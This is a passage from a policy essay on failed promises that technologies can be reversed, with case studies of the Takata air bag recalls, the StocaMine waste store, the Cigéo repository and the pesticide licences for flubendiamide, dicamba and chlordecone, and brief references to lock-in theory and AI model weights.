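# Technologies that were supposed to be reversible: failed rollback promises and what they imply for AI

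## What it means to promise that a technology can be rolled back

A rollback claim is a statement, legal condition or assumption that people can undo a technology after its release if it proves harmful. The term comes from computing, where an operator rolls a program or database back to an earlier version. Companies and regulators have made such claims, or relied on them without saying so, for waste stores, pesticides, released organisms and online platforms, and they now do the same for AI models. Many of these claims have proved false. Part of the problem is that "rollback" covers four different promises, and some can hold for a technology while others fail.

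A faulty car part shows how the four differ. The Japanese company Takata made air bag inflators, the metal canisters that fill the bag with gas in a crash. Years of heat and humidity break down the propellant, which then burns too fast and can burst the canister, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. Honda issued the first recall in 2008, according to Auto Remarketing's *Still dangerous after all these years*. Carmakers have since recalled about 67 million Takata air bags in the United States, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

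Withdrawal means ending further supply or use. NHTSA ordered this in November 2015, when it required Takata to phase out the manufacture and sale of inflators with the suspect propellant (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA’s History on Takata*, 2015). NHTSA could ask for no more than a phase-out, because cars still needed air bags. It told worried owners to leave theirs connected, since most would work and a disabled one protects nobody. There was no fallback, the system that takes over when people withdraw a technology. Using figures up to March 2016, minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that about 4.6 million of the replacement inflators then in cars were also Takata's ammonium-nitrate type, including at least 2.1 million of the same kind under recall.

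Ending production did nothing about the inflators already on the road. Recovery of copies means collecting or destroying every instance already released, and for air bags dealers have to do this one car at a time, by replacing the inflator. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) describes a 2002 Accord that Honda recalled in 2011. Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner, but the part was never replaced, and the car was in a fatal crash in Kentucky. In February 2026, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*, the carmaker FCA told the owners of about 225,000 vehicles with unreplaced Takata inflators to stop driving them. FCA had by then replaced more than 6.6 million inflators. Because one figure counts vehicles and the other inflators, they don't give an exact completion rate, but the remainder is small. NHTSA's tables also have separate categories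 for scrapped, stolen and exported cars and, since 2022, for owners who refuse or never answer. An exported car drops out of the American count even though its inflator has not been replaced.

Repair means undoing the effects the technology has already had. Bursting Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and reportedly injured at least 400. Replacing every remaining defective inflator would complete the recovery and prevent further deaths, but it would not undo those 28.

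Restoration means returning to the state that existed before deployment, and it needs withdrawal, recovery and repair together. Suppose a Takata airbag inflator slightly injures a driver, who heals completely, and the dealer then fits a new part. Some carmakers, short of better parts, were fitting new Takata inflators of the same design, which develop the same fault as they age. Takata later had to recall those too, as Good Morning America's *Additional 10 million Takata air bag inflators recalled* reported. If the driver's car got one of these, repair would have succeeded, but the car would still need another recall to be safe.

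### Said, written or assumed

Rollback claims come in three grades, and the difference lies in the evidence.

A stated promise is one that somebody made in public. To put a case in this grade, one needs the words and the speaker, and preferably the date. In the air bag recall, for example, NHTSA assures owners on its website that every defective air bag "must be—and will be—replaced". This promises complete recovery, with no exception for owners who cannot be found, and it is hard to reconcile with the cars still on FCA's list.

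The evidence for a written condition is the clause itself, in a law, licence or contract, which states who owes what to whom, and by when. NHTSA's 2015 order, for example, required carmakers to provide final remedies for all affected vehicles by the end of 2019. NHTSA's later schedule, which ran to September 2020 for the last group of cars, set dates by which carmakers must have the parts available. The written duty was therefore narrower than the public promise, because a carmaker could meet the schedule by stocking good inflators even if thousands of its customers never came in.

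An unstated assumption is one that people relied on without saying so. For instance, a recall that starts with a letter in the post depends on the owner getting the letter and acting on it, and the Kentucky case shows what happens when that fails. This grade is the easiest to abuse, because anyone who knows how a story ended can read an assumption of reversibility back into almost any decision. The absence of an exit plan may only mean that nobody thought about reversal. This grade therefore requires positive evidence of reliance, such as a budget, a design or a safety assessment that makes sense only if people could later reverse the decision. Without such evidence, the entry should be that nobody promised anything.

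A harm that nobody promised to reverse is a different failure from a broken rollback promise. No one promised to reverse a fatal crash. Takata's fault was selling a dangerous part and then, as it admitted in 2015, failing to issue a timely recall when it knew of a defect. When a rollback promise is broken, somebody has accepted a risk partly because the technology seemed reversible. A regulator who believes a technology can be rolled back will license it on thinner evidence of safety, and a buyer will commit to it sooner. Better testing before release guards against unpromised harms, but guarding against broken promises requires testing the rollback itself.

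### Growing returns and lock-in

Withdrawal is the least demanding of the four, but even withdrawal tends to get harder with time. Lock-in is any process that makes a technology harder to give up the longer people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1989), gives the best-known account of it. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. Makers learn from use and improve the design, and with a standard or a network, each user also benefits from the others.

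*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces a numerical example from Arthur in which people choose one after another between two technologies, each taking whichever is worth more at that moment. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first adopter but gains 3 with every ten. The first person takes A. Because B improves only when people adopt it, its value stays at 4, and everyone after the first person takes A too.

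| Previous adopters | A's payoff if all of them chose A | B's payoff if all of them had chosen B | What the next person loses by choosing an untried B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 | 16 |

With a hundred adopters, B would return 34 and A only 20, but nobody gets the 34 because nobody will be the first to accept 4. The last column matters most for a rollback. To get the next person to choose B, an authority must make up a loss of 6 at the start, 11 after fifty adoptions and 16 after a hundred. A subsidy large enough to work early on would later change no one's choice. Arthur had made this point six years earlier in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), using the example of an island where all the drivers have come to keep to one side of the road. A small reward for changing sides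 would probably have no effect.

The model covers people choosing a technology for the first time, and in the 1983 version each person then keeps that technology for good. Applying the model to rollback takes a small further step, since a user who leaves A for an untried B loses the same 16 and also has to retrain or re-equip.

Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who have long disputed how common lock-in is, think the table leaves out most of what real buyers and sellers do. If early adopters know that a hundred more are coming, they can see that everyone would do better with B and choose it from the start. If somebody owns B, the owner has good reason to pay the first users to take it and earn the money back later. Lock-in to the worse choice also requires that the technology that starts out worse improve faster, which need not happen. Their favourite counterexample is home video, where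 Sony's Betamax had a two-year lead over VHS but lost it quickly because VHS tapes ran longer. Arthur, by contrast, found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Both can be right, because expecting others to choose a technology gives a buyer more reason to choose it, whether it is A or B.

Much of this debate doesn't matter for rollback. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis deny that markets often stay with a choice that people know to be worse and could profitably leave. But they regard it as commonplace that people choose on poor information and end up with outcomes that are "regrettable and costly to change", which is enough to make a rollback claim false. Their argument also implies that an owner willing to pay people to switch can sometimes break a lock-in, so a promise of withdrawal backed by money deserves more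 trust than one without.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Growing returns explain why a technology becomes more expensive to abandon. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already linked that to a problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

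A later law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, traces the knowledge gap to effects that appear only after people have built a technology, deployed it, scaled it up and worked it into their social and economic lives. Those same steps make the technology expensive to remove.

Takata's inflators partly fit the pattern. The propellant needed years in hot, damp places to become dangerous, and by then the inflators were in cars from many manufacturers. But some of the delay came from Takata itself, which NHTSA found had given it selective, incomplete or inaccurate data going back to at least 2009. Collingridge also thought people were sometimes to blame when knowledge came late. Genus and Stirling highlight his account of dogmatism, in which interests tied to an entrenched technology escape criticism with help from experts who depend on them.

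Collingridge also tried to explain why some technologies are harder to correct than others. He considered both control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and the time the remedy takes. Both rise with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He therefore preferred small steps with low fixed costs, and keeping other options open. Critics have found the division into early and late too blunt. Genus and Stirling report that some of them focus instead on the middle of a technology's development, when people are still deciding what it is for. That is probably also the best time to test a rollback, because there is something to withdraw and withdrawing it still costs little.

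A rollback claim therefore applies to a particular time. It can be true at release, when few people use the technology and anyone can stop using it, and false ten years later.

Six mechanisms defeat rollback claims, some of them no matter how much anyone is willing to spend. Persistence means that a substance stays in soil, water or bodies long after the last sale. Reproduction means that a released organism keeps multiplying while people try to recover it. Copies are duplicates of data, or of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), on machines the original holder cannot reach. Changed users are people whose habits or expectations a feature has altered, so restoring the old code does not undo the change in them. Dependence means that an organisation has built its work around a system and let the fallback decay. "Missing means" describes cases where somebody has the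 right to reverse a technology but lacks the machinery, money or physical access to do it, as at StocaMine, an underground waste store in France.

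## A legal right to reverse, without the means: the StocaMine waste store

StocaMine is a store for toxic industrial waste in a former potash mine at Wittelsheim, in Alsace, eastern France. In 1997 the prefect of Haut-Rhin, the French state's representative in the département, licensed it for thirty years on condition that the operator could bring the waste back up at any time. The operator stored about 42,000 tonnes some 550 metres underground. Roughly 2,400 tonnes have been removed, and the state intends to seal in the rest permanently.

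The mine was running out of potash, and potash employment in the area had fallen from nearly 14,000 people in 1950 to about 5,000 by 1986. The state-owned mining company, Mines de Potasse d'Alsace (MDPA), and its partners hoped to earn money by storing waste containing mercury, arsenic or cyanide, which no surface dump in France could take. The prefect at the time expected the store to create 90 jobs. It created 24, according to Vitoria Barreto's France 24 article *Stocamine* (2025).

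### What the licence promised

A law of 13 July 1992 allowed deep storage of dangerous products only for a limited time, and "the products must be withdrawn when the authorisation expires". *Rapport d'information sur le site de stockage souterrain de déchets Stocamine* (2018), by Thiébaut, Fuchs and Schellenberger, three members of the National Assembly who investigated the store, quotes this wording. But the same article of the law let the state extend a licence indefinitely after at least 25 years of operation, if the operator supplied an impact study and an account of the alternatives.

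The prefect's order of 3 February 1997 followed the law closely. Article 2 required the operator to remove the waste after thirty years unless it obtained a new licence. Until then, article 7 required it to run the store so that all or part of the waste could come out "at any time". It also required a fund large enough to pay for raising and treating the waste. In this report's terms, these are written conditions. They bound the operator but, like the conditions on a pesticide licence, had no effect on the material itself.

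Officials also publicly promised more than the order required. In a 1998 television interview, Pierre-Franck Chevet, who ran the regional industry inspectorate, called StocaMine "necessarily provisional" storage and said there would be an obligation to bring the waste back to the surface after thirty years. The order required that only if nobody renewed the licence. Thiébaut and colleagues concluded that the project's publicity had benefited from confusion between the ability to remove the waste and a commitment to remove it. Local people had accepted the store largely because of the promise. In 2012 the Conseil général du Haut-Rhin, the département's council, called reversibility the basis of the project in *Assainissement du site de stockage souterrain de déchets industriels spéciaux de Stocamine* and asked for the removal of all the harmful waste.

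Although a new licence could lawfully cancel the duty to remove the waste at the end, no licence could make up for failing to keep the waste removable until then.

### How the means of retrieval decayed

In 1996 INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, had advised the inspectorate that the storage would be reversible only if the operator knew exactly what lay where, the containers lasted, and the tunnels stayed open wide enough for people to handle the waste. All three conditions failed at least in part.

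Salt under pressure flows slowly, so the roof, walls and floor of a tunnel close in on whatever is inside. In 1997, engineers at the École des Mines in Paris forecast that a tunnel 2.8 metres high would still measure 2.1 metres a century later, a loss of 7 millimetres a year. Later modelling put the average loss at 21 millimetres a year, with 4 to 5 centimetres in some tunnels. Over the thirty years of the licence, the average tunnel would therefore lose about 63 centimetres instead of the forecast 21, and the worst would lose about half its height. The early forecast seems to have relied on a model in which the movement slows over time, but a constant rate fits the mine better.

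Commercial pressure made this worse. To break even, the store needed about 40,000 tonnes of waste a year, and it received little more than that in its whole working life. MDPA therefore dug some storage blocks two metres deeper, where the salt was purer and could be sold. That salt was also less stable, and the roofs there sagged more. The operator bolted the roofs of the access tunnels but did not maintain the storage tunnels, which are 225 metres long and so tightly packed that people could enter only the first part of each.

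The containers also failed. A 1991 brochure for residents had shown only steel drums, but much of the waste was stored in large fabric sacks on wooden pallets. The moving salt tore the sacks and broke the pallets.

The site's maps of the waste proved fairly accurate when a contractor later took samples, but the contents were less certain. In the summer of 2002 the director accepted sacks of debris from a burnt-out warehouse, although his deputy had doubts and the licence banned such mixtures. The sacks caught fire on 10 September in block 15, which held more than 1,800 tonnes of waste. Crews took two months to put the fire out, and the water they used damaged the tunnel. The store never took waste again, and almost every removal plan since then has left out block 15.

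The fund was the weakest part. The operator paid into it according to the tonnage stored, on the assumption that the business would make a profit. The fund could therefore grow only while the store did well, although it was most likely to be needed if the store failed. The business lost €16 million in under four years, and in 2015 the fund held €2.4 million, or about €58 for each tonne underground. The partial removal of 2014 to 2017 cost €42.3 million, nearly €18,000 for each tonne that left the mine. A full removal would cost less per tonne, because the crews also had to move and restack thousands of other packages to reach the ones they wanted. But the fund covered less than 6% of even this small operation.

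### Delay becomes the argument

After the fire, the waste could legally be removed. In 2004 parliament made it easier to choose permanent storage instead, by letting the state authorise it once deliveries had stopped for a year rather than after 25 years. Michel Sordi, the deputy who proposed the change, named StocaMine as a case it could cover. He later told the parliamentary inquiry that he had wanted all the options studied early, before the tunnels closed too far.

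The state and MDPA commissioned study after study. In the written question *Déchets ultimes*, Francis Hillmeyer warned the industry minister that access would soon become impossible because the ground kept moving while the debate went on. In 2011, ten members of an expert panel recommended removing the mercury waste and sealing in the rest, while two wanted everything removed. The ecology minister asked the industry minister for a decision but received no answer. Ministers finally chose partial removal in December 2012, reopened the consultation the next year, and then raised the target from 56% to 93% of the mercury.

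Work started in late 2014 and proved harder than expected. The salt had closed in, jamming or buckling drums, and crews had to bolt the roofs as they advanced. At one point MDPA studied cutting the target to 42%. The original target became achievable because the mine turned out to hold only about half as much mercury as the records had implied. By the end of 2017 the crews had removed 95% of the mercury, but only about 3% of all the packages. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, calls the operation a success in *Les Mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA) et le devenir du site Stocamine* (2024). The operation did show that a small part of the waste could be retrieved, though doing so was costly.

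In 2018 the government asked BRGM, the national geological survey, whether the remaining waste could still be removed. Its experts thought it could, except for the waste in block 15. They estimated that removal would take about eight years, after roughly two years of preparation that had to begin by early 2021. They expected the salt to have closed tightly around every remaining package by about 2029.

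| Date | What the state decided or learned |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | BRGM finds full removal outside block 15 still feasible if preparation starts by early 2021 |
| January 2019 | The ministry chooses sealing |
| February 2019 | After local protests, the minister orders another study of further removal |
| September 2020 | The consultants report that none of the larger removal plans can finish by 2027 |
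| January 2021 | The minister confirms sealing |
| February 2023 | BRGM finds that the conditions for removal no longer exist |

The local news site Obel Press, in *Stocamine* (2026), reports that Barbara Pompili, the minister in January 2021, said it was time to "banish for ever the word reversibility". The Cour des comptes does not record that phrase, but reports that she decided against removal because it had no proven benefit and would put workers at serious risk. The auditors wrote in 2024 that full removal could still have been considered in the 2010s but had since become dangerous. They had criticised the state's passivity in 2014, and they put the extra cost of winding up MDPA since then at €226 million.

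### The case for sealing and the case against

The state has a serious case for leaving the waste in place that does not depend on the delay. INERIS compared the options and found that most of the harm would come from handling, repacking and transporting the waste, so the plan that moved the least would do the least damage. Any waste removed would probably go to another mine or a surface dump. About three quarters of the remaining packages hold material that does not dissolve, such as asbestos and incinerator ash.

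The main concern is the aquifer above the mine, one of the largest reserves of groundwater in Europe. Water will slowly fill the old mine, and the salt could push polluted brine upwards as it closes. The plan is to surround the waste with twelve concrete barriers and backfill the empty tunnels. INERIS estimated that barriers would hold back the brine for at least a thousand years and cut the volume that could become polluted from 7 million cubic metres to at most 7,000. BRGM calculated that if the barriers failed, contaminated brine might rise at 0.7 cubic metres a year into an aquifer of 35 billion cubic metres. A 2020 study estimated that sealing would cost €128 million and removing everything outside block 15 would cost up to €456 million.

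The objectors, led by the environmental association Alsace Nature and a coalition called Déstocamine, distrust the flooding forecasts, which keep changing. In 1996 the operator's hazard study estimated that water would take more than 1,500 years to reach the waste. The estimate fell to 380 years by 2004 and to 240 in the 2015 application to close the site. In 2016 outside reviewers expected flooding to begin within 72 years. They still thought the barriers would work, but Frédéric Bierry, president of the European Collectivity of Alsace, said in January 2025 that the flooding studies had used a 1910 figure for the thickness of the shaft lining and ignored the corrosion since. Marcos Buser, a Swiss geologist who was one of the two dissenters in 2011, told Barreto that removal is still possible and that people will one day say "they were crazy not to remove this waste". Buser also suspects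 that the mine holds undeclared waste, a suspicion that the 2002 fire makes hard to dismiss. The objectors point to Asse, a German salt mine where operators plan to recover nuclear waste with remote-controlled machines. The audit court answers that the two mines are too different to compare and that the machines are years from ready.

The evidence about the aquifer favours the state, but less strongly than the number of its studies (134 by September 2023) suggests, because many of them share the same assumptions about flooding. The objectors are right about reversibility. The state licensed the store in 1997 as one from which the waste could be removed at any time, but by 2023 its own geologists had found that this was not possible.

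### What the courts decided

The prefect authorised permanent storage in March 2017. The Cour administrative d'appel de Nancy annulled that authorisation in October 2021 (*Stocamine*) because MDPA had not shown that it had the money and nobody had reassessed its financial guarantees since 1997. The prefect then tried to start sealing as an interim safety measure. His order (Préfecture du Haut-Rhin, 2022) still described the original licence as allowing "reversible" storage. The Strasbourg administrative court struck the order down in January 2023 because he could not use a temporary power to authorise permanent works.

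A new licence followed in September 2023. A Strasbourg judge suspended it that November and ordered the prefect to have the site maintained, but in February 2024 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, overturned the suspension. It found that full removal was no longer conceivable and that sealing was urgent. In the main case, the objectors asked the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025) for upkeep that would preserve the option of removal. They also accused MDPA of deliberately neglecting the tunnels. The parliamentary report confirms the neglect but points to money and a lack of space, not intent. On 17 June 2025 the court ruled that too little time remained to take the waste out safely, since safe access would last only until 2027 or 2028. Alsace Nature and the European Collectivity appealed to the court in Nancy, where the case was pending that July.

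Meanwhile the government had again taken up the reversibility of the burial, in an amendment to the 2024 budget bill. A deputy asked, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, what use the amendment was, given that the state had removed the mercury waste without any such law. The question is fair, because sealing ends with filling in the two remaining shafts, Joseph and Else. Retrieving the waste after that would require a new shaft, which Senator Sabine Drexler estimates would take three years to dig and cost €70 million.

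The shafts are failing in any case. The hoist in the Else shaft is near the end of its life. In 2023 a German firm found advanced corrosion in the lining of the Joseph shaft, between 70 and 125 metres down, and recommended a steel sleeve. On 6 December 2026 the Senate adopted Drexler's amendment providing €5 million for that work, which the National Assembly still has to approve. Drexler complains that the Senate adopts all her amendments on StocaMine but the state acts on none of them. The thirty-year licence of 1997 would have expired in early 2027, which would have triggered the duty to remove the waste.

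### Cigéo: reversing decisions and retrieving waste

France has made the same promise for a much larger store. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, plans to put the most dangerous nuclear waste in Cigéo, a deep repository near Bure in eastern France. Parliament chose deep storage with a hundred years of reversibility in a law of 28 June 2006, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. A law of 25 July 2016 defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and change course. This includes the possibility of retrieving packages already in place, and the licence must guarantee reversibility for at least a hundred years.

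Specialists separate the two halves of that definition. Reversibility, in the strict sense, is about decisions and whether people can still stop, wait or choose another method. Retrievability is about the packages and whether a crew can reach them and bring them up. A Sénat report on Cigéo from the 2025–26 session uses "reversibility" for the store and "retrievability" for the packages. At StocaMine the decision stayed open for years while the packages became harder to reach, until that difficulty settled the decision. Global Chance (2024), an association of independent energy experts, describes reversibility as the ability of future generations to go back on the choice "and therefore" to recover the waste easily. StocaMine shows that people who can still change the decision can recover the waste easily only if the roof bolts and hoists are maintained every year and there are still workers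 who know how to mine salt.

The parliamentary Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires reported that many people questioned Cigéo's reversibility even though the law requires it. Its members contrasted the hundred years of reversibility with a project that commits "10,000 generations". Chevet, who by then headed the nuclear safety authority, defended the condition to them by saying that a better technology might appear within a century. That is a good reason to want the option, but Andra expects to be operating the site, with its tunnels open, for most of those hundred years anyway, so the guarantee covers the time when retrieval is easiest.

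Cigéo has some protections that StocaMine lacked. Its tunnels will run through clay, and the 2016 law requires trial retrievals during a pilot phase, before full operation. Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), from the national association of local nuclear information committees, describes the steps between the pilot and full operation. Andra reports on the pilot, the safety authority and a scientific commission give their opinions, and a parliamentary office assesses the result. The government then presents a bill "adapting" the conditions of reversibility, and the safety authority can license full operation only after that. Parliament could use the bill to tighten the conditions once the trials have shown what retrieval costs, or to loosen them, as it did for StocaMine in 2004.

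## Pesticides: withdrawing the licence does not withdraw the chemical

StocaMine's waste stayed in one mine, even as the means of raising it decayed. Farmers spread a pesticide over thousands of fields, where nobody can collect it. Regulators who want to be able to change course therefore put conditions in the product's sales licence. These conditions govern future sales but do not affect the chemical already in the soil, and regulators often exempt stock still in dealers' warehouses.

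### Flubendiamide: a promise to ask for cancellation

Flubendiamide is an insecticide that kills caterpillars. The German chemical company Bayer sold it in the United States as Belt. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it a conditional registration, a licence that lets a company start selling while it finishes some of the required studies. EPA worried that the chemical and one of its breakdown products would build up in ponds and streams and kill the small invertebrates that fish eat. Bayer and its partner Nichino therefore accepted an unusual written condition that they would request cancellation themselves if EPA concluded from the data that the product did unreasonable harm.

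EPA told the companies on 29 January 2016 that it had reached that conclusion, and gave them a week to send the request. They refused. According to EPA's *Flubendiamide*, the agency then started to cancel the registrations because the companies had broken the terms of registration.

Bayer's defence was partly legal. In AgroPages' *Bayer CropScience prepares for EPA review of Belt SC Insecticide*, Sargent, who handled regulatory affairs at Bayer, argued that section 6(e) of the US pesticide law did not let EPA cancel a conditionally registered product in this way, even if the company had agreed to it. Bayer believed it was entitled to a full independent review of the data first. Sargent said Bayer had accepted the clause because it was confident that it could meet the conditions. A company that does not expect to have to carry out a promise gives up little by signing it, so Bayer's signature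 was weak evidence that it would comply.

The dispute over section 6(e) mattered because it determined the scope of the hearing. In an ordinary cancellation, the maker can contest whether the pesticide is harmful, and the case can take years. A hearing under section 6(e) settles only whether the company met its condition and what should happen to the remaining stock, and the law allows 75 days for it. An EPA administrative judge ruled for the agency on the narrower question. The Environmental Appeals Board, EPA's internal court of appeal, upheld the cancellation at the end of July 2016, six months after the finding. The clause had worked, but only after litigation. Bayer had a fair complaint that the clause let EPA cancel the pesticide without anyone outside the agency testing its scientific finding. The company maintained that years of measurements in farm ponds contradicted the agency's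 models.

The board then sided with Bayer on existing stocks, the product already made and shipped when a registration ends, and overruled the strict limits EPA had proposed. Bayer (2016) announced that distributors and retailers could sell what they had left and growers could use it. EPA had already confirmed that farmers could legally sell crops treated with it. Recovery of copies would have meant collecting the unsold Belt, but the order let farmers spray it. Nobody had promised to remove the residue that eight seasons of spraying had already left in ponds.

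### Dicamba: a trial that created its own demand

The licence for dicamba had a stronger safeguard, an expiry date. Dicamba is a weedkiller that farmers have used for more than fifty years, mostly to clear fields before crops come up, because it also kills broadleaf crops and trees. It drifts on the wind, and it can turn to vapour hours or days after spraying and move a mile or more. Monsanto, the American seed and chemical company that Bayer bought in 2018, developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate dicamba, so farmers could spray it over the growing crop.

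Many wanted to because they had lost their fallback. Fletcher (2020) explains how this happened in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal appeal ruling. Monsanto's earlier weedkiller, glyphosate, was so convenient that many farmers sold their tilling equipment and stopped buying other herbicides. By 2008, 92% of American soybeans came from glyphosate-resistant seed. Then the weeds became resistant to glyphosate too.

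In November 2016 EPA registered Monsanto's new dicamba product, XtendiMax, for use over growing crops. *Dicamba XtendiMax Conditional Registration* (EPA, 2016) set the registration to expire automatically on 9 November 2018 unless EPA found that damage outside the sprayed fields was not occurring at "unacceptable frequencies or levels". Any extension would end by November 2021 unless EPA made the same finding about resistant weeds. In its press release, EPA (2016) told the public that the time limits would allow the agency "to either let it expire or to easily make the necessary ...", and that it did not expect any off-site damage.

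The claim was reasonable as far as the soil was concerned. EPA gave dicamba a half-life of 6 days in soil with oxygen, so only about 3% would remain a month after spraying. (Without oxygen the half-life is 141 days.) If farmers had stopped spraying, most of the chemical would have gone by the next spring, but the seed was the obstacle to withdrawal.

| Year | Acres planted with dicamba-tolerant seed | Herbicide drift complaints in 16 states |
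|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 1.75 million | just under 1,250 |
| 2017 | 27 million | more than 3,000 |
| 2018 | 56 million | more than 2,250 |

Fletcher gives these figures, and the complaints cover all herbicides. Before 2016 the states had received just under 1,000 complaints a year. Monsanto sold the seed for the 2016 season before EPA had approved any spray to go with it, and some growers reportedly sprayed older dicamba illegally. In 2017, the first legal season, farmers sprayed almost 10 million pounds of dicamba on growing soybeans and cotton. Their total use on the two crops had been less than 0.8 million pounds a year over the previous five years. University weed scientists estimated that drift damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017, about 4% of the national crop. EPA's pesticide director told a meeting that "2018 cannot look like 2017".

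Complaints fell in 2018 while the acreage doubled. EPA had limited spraying to daylight hours and lower winds, which may explain part of the fall. There were also fewer vulnerable fields, because dicamba cannot hurt tolerant soybeans, and by 2018 these covered as many as 50 million acres, well over half the crop. Reporting was incomplete too, and an Indiana official thought only one affected farmer in ten filed a complaint.

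Farmers without tolerant seed had a strong reason to buy it. In June 2018 Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, said of part of the state that "if you don't have Xtend soybean, your crop is going to be cupped". Xtend is Monsanto's brand of tolerant seed, and cupped leaves are a sign of dicamba damage. According to *CBD v. EPA* (2024), a later ruling by a federal court in Arizona, the judges who decided the 2020 case found it "clear" that drift was coercing farmers into planting tolerant crops as a defence, an effect EPA had ignored.

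This is a harsher form of lock-in than the one in Arthur's model, where each new user makes the chosen technology better. Here each new user also made the alternative worse, because more spraying meant more drift onto ordinary soybeans. Farmers who bought tolerant seed for protection then had a reason to buy the spray, since they had already paid for a crop that could take it, and their spraying added to the drift. The trial was meant to show whether the damage was acceptable, but it also increased the number of farmers who would lose something if EPA ended it. Some of the demand came from dicamba's benefits rather than fear of neighbours' drift. The judges accepted that it helped farmers control difficult weeds and could slow resistance to other herbicides, but nobody has measured how many farmers bought the seed for each reason.

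### What happened when the deadline came

On 31 October 2018, nine days before the registration would have lapsed, EPA approved dicamba for two more years. Its acting head, Andrew Wheeler, said in the announcement that the extension was "providing certainty to all stakeholders for the upcoming growing season". Two years earlier the agency had valued the time limit because it left later decisions open, but by 2018 it was treating that uncertainty as a problem for farmers.

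The extension also ended the first lawsuit, which farm and environmental groups had brought against the 2016 registration. The court dismissed the case as moot because a new decision had replaced the old one. A short licence is meant to make mistakes easier to correct, but it can expire before a court rules on it, and opponents then have to start again.

They did, and in June 2020 the court annulled the registrations. Fletcher found that EPA had understated the planted acreage by as much as 25% and had refused to estimate the damage. The agency had also relied on a label, by then forty pages long, that hardly anyone could follow. An Iowa cooperative had calculated that even the simpler 2017 rules left it only 44 hours of lawful spraying time in the season. EPA had kept its promise to change the registration easily, tightening the label twice in two years, but each change made the label harder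 to obey.

The ruling came on 3 June, when farmers had already planted tolerant crops and had no other plan for the weeds. Five days later EPA issued a cancellation order that let them use existing stocks until the end of July. The agency argued that this protected health and the environment, because farmers would have to follow set application procedures. The argument has some merit, since farmers left with stock they couldn't use might spray it illegally or dump it. Still, the withdrawal began only when most of the season's spraying was over.

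By October the agency had approved dicamba again, this time until 2025. Wheeler said farmers now had "the certainty they need to make plans for their 2021 growing season" (EPA 2020). In a law review article, Centner concluded that EPA had again failed to account properly for the costs. In February 2024 the Arizona court annulled this approval too, because EPA had not given the public the required chance to comment. EPA again let dealers sell and farmers spray the stock already in the supply chain, through the 2024 season.

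No dicamba product was legal for spraying over soybeans and cotton in 2025. Farmers still grew both crops, so withdrawal was possible, though costly for those with resistant weeds. The withdrawal lasted one season. On 6 February 2026, exactly two years after the Arizona ruling, EPA registered three dicamba products. The National Agricultural Law Center counts this as the fourth approval since 2016, and the previous three all faced legal action.

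The new approval covers two growing seasons and halves the maximum yearly amount, and EPA (2026) promises to "adjust course quickly if new information emerges", nearly the same promise as in 2016. Bloomberg Government's *Environmental Groups Sue EPA for Greenlighting Dicamba Herbicide* (2026) reports that the groups that won in 2020 went back to the same court on 20 February. One of them, the National Family Farm Coalition (2026), objects that the rules are looser in other ways. Farmers may now spray in July and August, and EPA has dropped a 100-foot buffer that protected endangered species.

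The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial, Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026) reports that, according to records released after a lawsuit, EPA asked Bayer which restrictions would be enough, and the company's choices in May 2025 closely resembled the final rules. The Center helped sue for the records and is a party to the new case. The records show that the company that sells the seed and the spray helped set the terms of the trial, but they don't prove that the rules are too weak, because regulators routinely consult manufacturers.

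In *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*, Hickman (2026) counts the approval among several recent industry victories. In *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees*, Bauer (2026) reported that dicamba was still controversial in the Midwest during the first season under the new rules.

In the ten years since 2016, EPA has never let a dicamba registration lapse on its own. Both times a registration ended, a court ended it.

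### Chlordecone: a provisional licence and a lasting chemical

France's experience with chlordecone is much worse, because the chemical persists. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique, two French Caribbean islands, used this insecticide against weevils. A French expert committee on toxic products had advised against it in the late 1960s, but the agriculture ministry provisionally authorised its sale in 1972.

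A provisional authorisation is a written condition, since the state can decline to renew it, but it applied only to sales. Nobody is known to have promised that the soil would recover, or to have relied on its recovery, so the entry for the soil is "no rollback claim".

Late knowledge, the problem Collingridge described, explains little of what followed. In 1975 the American factory that made chlordecone, in Hopewell, Virginia, closed after its workers developed tremors and other signs of poisoning. French agronomists found the chemical in the islands' soils and rivers in 1977, and a second report in 1980 described its build-up in wildlife. In 1981 the ministry nonetheless replaced the provisional licence with full approval.

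France withdrew its approval of chlordecone in 1990, but ministers let growers keep using it until September 1993. The extension was much like EPA's existing-stocks orders but far longer. In all, growers spread roughly 300 tonnes.

### How long the soil stays polluted

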